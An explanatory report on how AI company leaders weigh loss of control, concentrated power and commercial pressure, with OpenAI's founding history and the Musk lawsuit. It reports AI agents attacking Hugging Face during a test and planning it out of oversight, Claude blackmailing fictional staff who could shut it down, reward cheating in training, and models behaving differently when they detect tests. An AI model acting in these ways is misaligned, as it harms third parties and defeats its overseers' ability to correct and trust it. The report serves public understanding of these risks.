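# Loss of control, concentrated power and commercial pressure: how AI leaders weigh them, and whether developers should hold back

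## What are the two dangers, and where does commercial pressure come in?

On 14 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published two posts on X about AI development. He wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) describes the "narrow middle path" Altman wants to take, on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control.

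Two days before Altman's posts, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the gains in their most powerful models so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed and adopted the word "pacing", but insisted that it did not mean stopping. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that quotes the posts at length, he conceded that monitoring and other safety measures make development slower and more expensive, but said that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness. His own company is a large source of that pressure. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the heads of these companies fear the race but are also trying to win it.

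### The companies

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies can afford to train one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

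In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta. Microsoft also builds models, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke in favor of slower development in September 2026. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

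### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that shape their future. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews the ones in use, looks for a model in defence, aviation and nuclear safety, and finds nothing that policymakers could simply adopt. Bengio and colleagues define it narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The research organisation Apollo Research instead grades cases by severity, in a scheme that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. A "deviation" does harm without national consequences, a "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent.

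Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, can fail even when developers are careful and well-intentioned, because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the model until it scores well, and the developers find out afterwards what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues give two small examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A similar error in a far more capable system could lead it to conceal its actions or resist shutdown in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to give it.

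Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires three conditions at once. An AI system must have the abilities to get around human oversight, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities. They also found that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will detect problems in time.

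The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* describes more recent evidence. It cites an OpenAI incident report, which found that about 700 of the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity test, and they planned the attack in messages that OpenAI had not authorised. This probably counts as a deviation on Apollo's scale, and it falls well short of the threshold that Bengio and colleagues set. But the agents attacked a real company outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not wanted them to.

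Altman's phrase about losing "control of the future" doesn't specify how quickly the loss would happen. *Signals in the Noise* recounts that early writing on AI safety treated it as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. A newer account holds that there may never be a single moment when control is lost. In this account, AI systems gradually take over work in companies, markets and government, people come to depend on them, and human influence declines without any system having seized control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a mixed case, in which weaknesses accumulate gradually until a trigger causes a collapse.

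Whether fast or slow, loss of control can be *active*, where the AI system works against oversight, or *passive*, where people stop exercising oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives two reasons why people might stop: they trust the system's decisions, or competition pushes them to delegate. A freight company whose staff check every routing decision will lose orders to one that lets the software decide, even if both managers would rather keep the staff. Commercial pressure can therefore cause loss of control among AI developers' customers, as well as hurry the developers themselves.

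AI companies face the same pressure when deciding how much of their AI research to delegate to their models. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A developer that lets its models do more of this work may move faster than one that insists on human review. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, rejected the idea of a gradual handover to AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* notes that Altman named competitive pressure among the things companies must account for to prevent such a handover.

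### Concentration of power

Concentration of power means that AI gives one person, company or state power that others can no longer check. This can happen even when the AI behaves exactly as its operators intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deliberately includes such cases, because the problem lies in the relationship between the people who control the AI and everyone else.

Obedient AI can even increase the danger of concentrated power. A dictator today depends on supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this dependence would end if AI systems aligned with the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. Solving alignment, in the sense of making AI do what its operator wants, would therefore do a great deal to prevent loss of control but nothing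 to prevent concentrated power, which would depend on who the operator is and who can overrule them.

Companies and states would gain such power in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies would gain it through self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing power, until people might need systems controlled by a handful of firms to take part in ordinary life. States would gain it through surveillance and automated administration. A company might also hold power that outsiders cannot see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system before anyone else and begin to use it for their own ends. A government already has police, courts and an army, and needs AI only to make them cheaper and more obedient. Companies and governments can also strengthen each other. One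 anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, pictured the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it to watch its citizens.

That survey defines the danger more broadly than Altman does, to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The narrower definition is more useful for judging what developers should do, because a company can grow very rich and still answer to courts, regulators and customers who can leave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. It also cautions that spreading powerful AI widely does not make it safe, since many owners may be harder to monitor than a few.

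The two dangers are harder to separate with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI warned that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A ruler or company that relied on such a system to hold power might therefore lose that power.

### Where a developer can hold back

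Developers build frontier models in stages, and could slow down at any of them. After collecting and cleaning the data, a company *pretrains* the model. It feeds a neural network vast amounts of text, images and sound, while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The company then refines the model, largely through *reinforcement learning*: the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that runs. The company alternates this training with rounds of *testing*. Once satisfied with the results, it can use the model internally, and finally *release* it to customers or the public.

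Companies held back at several of these points in the autumn of 2026. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which slightly slows recursive self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* explains that OpenAI now prepares a *safety case* before reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to raise capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a given training run or release is acceptably safe.

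Most earlier safety policies focused on the finished model and whether to release it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that companies now need tools for the development stage as well. One reason is that the Hugging Face attack took place during testing. Another is the danger of concentrated power, because a company that withholds a model from the public but keeps training it and using it internally reserves the model's capability for itself.

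Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave later. OpenAI said in its November statement that models have also become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants developers to agree on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they must show stronger safeguards before continuing. The condition for passing the first threshold would be *monitorability*, or how well people can follow and check what a model is doing and why. The last decision is whether to release the model. Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, while a company that only sells access can still withdraw or restrict its model.

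### Six months' delay

A developer exercises voluntary restraint when it delays, limits or gives up training or release without being legally required to. This restraint is unilateral if one company acts alone and coordinated if several act together.

Suppose a company's tests leave its researchers unsure whether they can monitor a new model, and the company delays all further training and the release by six months. The researchers can use that time to study the model, improve the monitoring and secure the system against theft. But the company keeps paying for its staff and chips, and customers who would have bought the new model buy a competitor's. A rival that was four months behind and didn't pause is two months ahead when the delay ends.

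The effect of the delay depends a good deal on that rival. If the rival is as careful as the company that paused, the world has gained some safety and the company that paused has borne the loss. If it is less careful, the developer with the weaker safeguards now has the most capable model, and the six months of safety work went into a model that no longer leads. The rival may also answer to a government or an owner whom the first company would not trust with such power. In that case, a delay meant to prevent loss of control has made a dangerous concentration of power more likely. None of this would follow if the rival had been a year behind. The description "a rival we trust less" is also not neutral, since every company in the field can apply it to the others.

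Competition can also do good. OpenAI argues in its November statement that commercial rivalry gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI profits from that rivalry, so the claim needs examining, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. Several strong developers can check one another, but they do so partly by moving fast, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

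In September, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It says that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers hold to comparable standards. Umoh points out that the limits Amodei proposed also depend on the industry acting together.

According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, *The Washington Post* had noted by early November that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down. That is awkward for both companies, but it does not prove that they have not held back. Altman's definition of pacing allows new models, provided they are fewer or later than they would otherwise have been, and outsiders who see only the releases cannot tell how much sooner they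 might have come.

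## Why did people who feared AI found companies to build it?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, its largest early donor, wanted a rival to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. He later testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in the field and that he had wanted a "counterpoint", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk and his co-founder Sam Altman have both said they did not want any one person to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks.

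Altman's first plan relied on the board to keep the technology safe. In November 2015 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. His email is in a collection that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had himself favoured a for-profit company, and it chose the messages and blacked out some passages. This makes the collection one side's evidence, but it contains much that embarrasses OpenAI's leaders.

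### From counterweight to competitor

In February 2016 Musk wrote to his co-founders that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who later became chief scientist, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He thought large computing clusters helped but mattered less than talented people.

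By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and its performance kept improving as the researchers added processors. He now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not finish a single large one sooner, so a university could keep up with Google. New methods let hundreds of processors work together on one experiment. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

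In July he asked for 5,000 graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks, to replace OpenAI's 600. He estimated that the equipment would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, already had about 100,000 such processors.

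Donors could have paid for the first year of that plan but were unlikely to pay for the later ones. Musk, for example, initially pledged $1 billion but contributed roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Investors could supply much more, but they would want a return, which a non-profit cannot give them. On 13 July Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

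Musk soon found a second reason in China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He forwarded a newspaper article about the plan and warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at a later date, which he marked with question marks.

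OpenAI's ambitions had grown along with its budget. Sutskever's list of requirements for July included "an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is more than a counterweight to Google would need to keep level with it. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI would have a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Anyone at DeepMind who had read that would have had reason to fear OpenAI, the same reason OpenAI's founders had for fearing DeepMind.

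### The 2017 dispute over control

The founders spent the late summer of 2017 negotiating the terms of the for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who was a go-between, told Brockman that Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the shares and sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it. In mid-September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He planned for the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. He would effectively choose four of them, and called the resulting 25% influence the least he was comfortable with.

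A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it was a bad idea to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

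Musk had apparently assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer restrain whoever controlled it.

They had doubts about Altman too. His reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed, and they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier, because they had thought their shares were good enough. OpenAI had no outside shareholders yet, but the expectation of money had already affected how its founders thought about who should control AGI.

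Musk replied nine minutes after they sent the letter. He called it "the final straw" and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the non-profit or left to do something on their own. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" against Google and, according to OpenAI, proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla. He resigned as co-chair in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant without dramatic change at zero, and wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough because it needed "billions per year immediately".

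In March 2019 OpenAI announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company that the non-profit would govern. It could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. According to a draft reply to Musk from 2022, which OpenAI also published, the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He said that OpenAI's greatest asset was the moral high ground, and that to keep it, OpenAI had to show that it would not destroy the world in a race to the finish.

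OpenAI's 2018 Charter similarly promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and warns that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

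The promise doesn't apply if OpenAI is ahead, or if the leader is a company that OpenAI considers careless, which was the situation its founders feared most. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's values qualify. The next principle in the Charter requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocating policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI would therefore keep competing for the lead until a rival it trusted was about to win.

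OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Some people in the industry now make forecasts that would satisfy the two-year condition. Musk, for example, testified in 2026 that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. But OpenAI would also have to conclude that a particular competitor was both closer to AGI and trustworthy, and then give up much of its own business to help.

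OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause and the cap on returns as parts of the company's structure that gave it the right incentives. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) makes no such promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger them or offer to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, infers that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and the new principles do not withdraw it. But if OpenAI meant to keep the promise, it had good reason to repeat it in the new principles.

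Stepping aside would also fit badly with Altman's current answer to concentrated power. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", as Desmarais reports. The only solution he could see was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. If OpenAI instead handed its staff and computers to the leading project, it would reduce the race, but that project would have more power and one fewer competitor.

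### Anthropic's argument

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, with his sister Daniela as president. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the group had differed with OpenAI's leadership over how to develop powerful AI in a careful and trustworthy way, and that he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He rejected two common explanations for the split, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and its turn towards commercial products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Because he was describing a competitor, his account needs the same caution as OpenAI's selection of emails.

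Anthropic has defended its decision to build frontier models in several statements, among them *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular group of careful people builds it.
2. The outcome depends partly on which developers are at the front.
3. The most serious safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models.
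4. A company at the front can influence its competitors' practices and governments' rules more than an outsider can.
5. A company founded for the sake of safety will behave better in that position than the company that would otherwise occupy it.

It follows that safety-minded people should build frontier models themselves. OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way about Google.

Critics object that every company founded on this argument has given the others another competitor. Musk backed OpenAI to balance Google, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. None of the older companies withdrew. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI, said that "despite these risks" he was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". A new company also hires researchers, raises money for more chips and releases products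 that the others feel they must match. The first premise, that AI is coming anyway, may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, because AI arrives sooner when people who believe this decide to build it.

Anthropic conceded part of this in *Core Views*, writing that if safety research requires large models, that research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it added that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei also replies that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it so as not to look worse. His example is research into the inner workings of models, which he says other companies took up after Anthropic invested in it.

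This reply is most convincing for practices that require little sacrifice. A competitor can copy a research programme by hiring a team, but it would lose customers if it matched a long delay. It is also hard to judge whether Anthropic's good example has outweighed its effect in speeding up AI development, because nobody can observe how those years would have gone without the company. The objection is probably stronger against OpenAI's founding than against Anthropic's. In 2015 Google was so far ahead that a second well-funded laboratory did much to create the race, while by 2021 the race was already under way.

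The fifth premise is the one I would expect outsiders to doubt most, since founders make that judgement about themselves.

Sutskever and Brockman worked with Musk for almost two years before they decided it would be unsafe for him to have control, and Musk later came to distrust them too.

### The board dismisses Altman

A careful founder may change, or may prove less careful than colleagues thought, so somebody has to be able to overrule him. At OpenAI, that was the job of the non-profit's board. Under the investment terms quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, the for-profit company's duty to the mission and the Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and the company might never make one.

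In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, complaining that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). Former directors later testified to a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever, a board member who took part in the dismissal, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

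Altman returned five days later. Most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's main investor, which had offered them jobs. The directors gave way, and a new board took over, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce.

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman expected that people's ability to leave would matter little once OpenAI was close to AGI. In 2023 it mattered more than the board's legal authority, and it protected Altman, the chief executive. The directors could dismiss him, but they could not run the company without the people who were ready to leave with him. Many of those people also owned equity that would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed.

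The board said it dismissed Altman over his candour, not over a dangerous model, so the crisis did not directly test whether directors could halt a training run or a release. But a board that cannot make a dismissal last would probably struggle to impose any other decision that staff and investors opposed. Olson, a columnist, sees little chance that the present board would try to dismiss him again, and writes that its new members are pressing the company harder to deliver returns.

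### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit's purpose to enrich themselves. In a filing quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, he described OpenAI and Microsoft as building a "for-profit monopoly". He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of a restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025. OpenAI replied that he was trying to weaken a competitor of xAI. When the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, each side claimed the other had tried to take control.

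Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control of the for-profit company only in its early days, but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said perhaps he should pass it to his children. Brockman told the court that Musk had at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive, but then "said people needed to know he was in charge".

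Musk testified that he could have founded OpenAI as an ordinary company but deliberately chose a non-profit "for the public good". He also thought that his stake in any for-profit company should reflect his position as its largest backer. In an email of September 2017, he asked for initial control and said that it would be temporary, which supports Altman on the first point and Musk on the second. Nobody can now establish whether he would have given up control, and his co-founders worried that he would be able to refuse.

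Musk's lawyers focused on Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. When a lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so". The evidence that Musk sought control is stronger, because it includes his own written proposal. The case against Altman rests mainly on former colleagues' accounts of his conduct, though several of them had worked closely with him and made similar complaints.

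Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk at $5,000 an hour. He told the court that whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage over everyone else. He described the "winner take all" struggle for that position as itself a threat to humanity, a warning that applies to Musk's company as much as to Altman's.

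The court never decided who was right. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims the same day. The verdict form covered only the time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors concluded that any harm to Musk had happened earlier.

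Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. xAI was also pursuing an appeal against OpenAI that summer, in a separate case about trade secrets.

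## How do the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI weigh the dangers?

Dario Amodei set out his views in two long essays published in January and June 2026. Altman has written only short statements, and much of his position comes from interviews and podcasts. He is easier to quote than Amodei, but his views are harder to determine because he rarely explains in detail how an idea would work.

### Amodei on loss of control

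In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an AI model that outdoes leading experts in most fields and could run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. In January he thought such AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer.

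He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might be hostile, or terrorists might hire its people. A dictator or company that controlled it might use it to dominate everyone else. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could put large numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could cause unforeseen harm.

Amodei calls the danger of AI having hostile intentions "autonomy risk", and he rejects two extreme views of it. One is that AI cannot turn on its makers because they train it to follow instructions. He answers that models already disobey. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same.

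Amodei disagrees with those who think an AI takeover is inevitable. They argue that power helps with almost any task, so a model that learns to complete many different tasks will also learn to seek power, and will eventually seek it at people's expense. He thinks this argument is plausible but doesn't prove that a takeover will happen. It assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among those characters.

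His own argument needs fewer assumptions. Training produces strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and coherent, some will be destructive, and a more capable model can do more damage. The causes can be hard to guess. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments.

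This version of the argument is more convincing than a claim of inevitability, but Amodei doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is, saying only that the probability is real and measurable. He wants developers to give models a stable character through a written "constitution" of values, study their inner workings, monitor them in use, and publish what goes wrong. He also wants legislation, because one careless company could endanger everyone even if the others had excellent safety practices.

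### Amodei on who could seize power

Amodei fears four uses of AI in particular: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. With all four, a ruler would hardly need the supporters whose refusal now limits dictators. Amodei ranks the possible culprits by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. In descending order of concern, they are:

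1. the Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state;
2. democracies that are competitive in AI, whose governments could turn these tools on their own citizens;
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres, which could seize the equipment but could not develop frontier models with it;
4. AI companies, which have the expertise, the data centres and daily contact with millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

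Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to put companies on the list. Companies may belong higher on it. A company can use its newest model before any government or customer has seen it. Amodei also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the leader could get further and further ahead. He uses this argument to explain why an authoritarian country must not take the lead, but it applies just as well to a company. He could reply that a government can send the police to a data centre, but that works only if the government knows what is happening inside. This is one reason he wants more scrutiny of companies.

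He proposes different remedies for each culprit. He wants democracies to stop selling China chips, chip-making tools and data centres, which he considers perhaps the most important single measure. He wants democratic governments to use AI for defence, but never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. For companies, he thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. Companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use vast computing power without accountability, and not to manipulate the public through their products.

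### The commercial trap

Amodei concedes that these remedies conflict with each other. Building AI carefully takes time, and democracies that take too long may fall behind autocracies. Weapons that protect a democracy and surveillance meant to stop terrorists could also help its government oppress people.

AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and Amodei calls this a "trap" because people find it very difficult to restrain anything so valuable. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier, a program that detects and blocks answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, this accounts for close to 5% of the total running cost. A competitor could save that money by leaving the classifier out, and when Amodei wrote, nothing required companies to keep theirs. If companies are tempted to save 5%, they must be far more tempted to skip a six-month delay.

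In January Amodei thought it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI development or even slow it substantially. If one company held back, he argued, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He made the more modest proposal of using export controls to put China a few years behind, so that the democracies could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. When he called for pacing in September, he was asking companies to do more than this.

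Export controls also benefit Anthropic, because they handicap its Chinese competitors while chipmakers bear most of the lost sales. Amodei's support for them is therefore weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, though that doesn't make the policy wrong. He points out that Anthropic has also publicly disagreed with the US government, against the advice of many people, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. That suggests a company can speak its mind without hurting its business, but stopping a training run costs much more.

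### From disclosure to a power to block

In January Amodei wanted the law to begin with transparency. Developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, as laws in California and New York already required. Stricter rules could follow once the dangers were clearer. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had seen the problem with early rules in Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the effort while some of the biggest risks were not on the list.

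By June he thought the evidence had arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks, and he expected biological and autonomy risks to follow. He now compared AI models to aircraft and proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American planes:

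- A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

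The testers could work for a government agency or for government-authorised private organisations. Amodei added that regulators might eventually need harsher powers if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

This is a large change in what he asks of the state, and it depends heavily on the tests. In January Amodei had explained why they might be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings so that it no longer treated a situation as a test. The comparison with aviation makes the regulator's job look easier than it is, because an aircraft does not perform better when it is being inspected. A regulator could partly make up for this by examining a model's inner workings and its record in use.

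The proposal also focuses on release. Amodei does not say whether the government could stop a company from using a blocked model internally.

A power to block models also strengthens democratic governments, which came second on Amodei's January list. He answers that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, so both need checks. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and let a court or legal panel switch off those that the armed forces use abroad. He would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action from the government a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

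For companies, Amodei cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI's non-profit board had a similar purpose, but it could not sustain its dismissal of Altman. Amodei says the industry should look for stronger mechanisms, but he doesn't explain how a body like the trust would prevail if staff and investors sided with the chief executive.

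### Altman's case for many hands

In *Our principles*, Altman describes one possible future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and another in which power is spread among the public. He wants OpenAI to bring about the second by putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, go further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) and promise everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

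They present wide access as a safety measure as well as a matter of fairness. They argue that cars became broadly beneficial because societies developed seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests. If people use each new generation of AI as it appears, they can find its weaknesses and prepare defences before the next one arrives. Altman calls this "iterative deployment" and says OpenAI also needs technical safety work.

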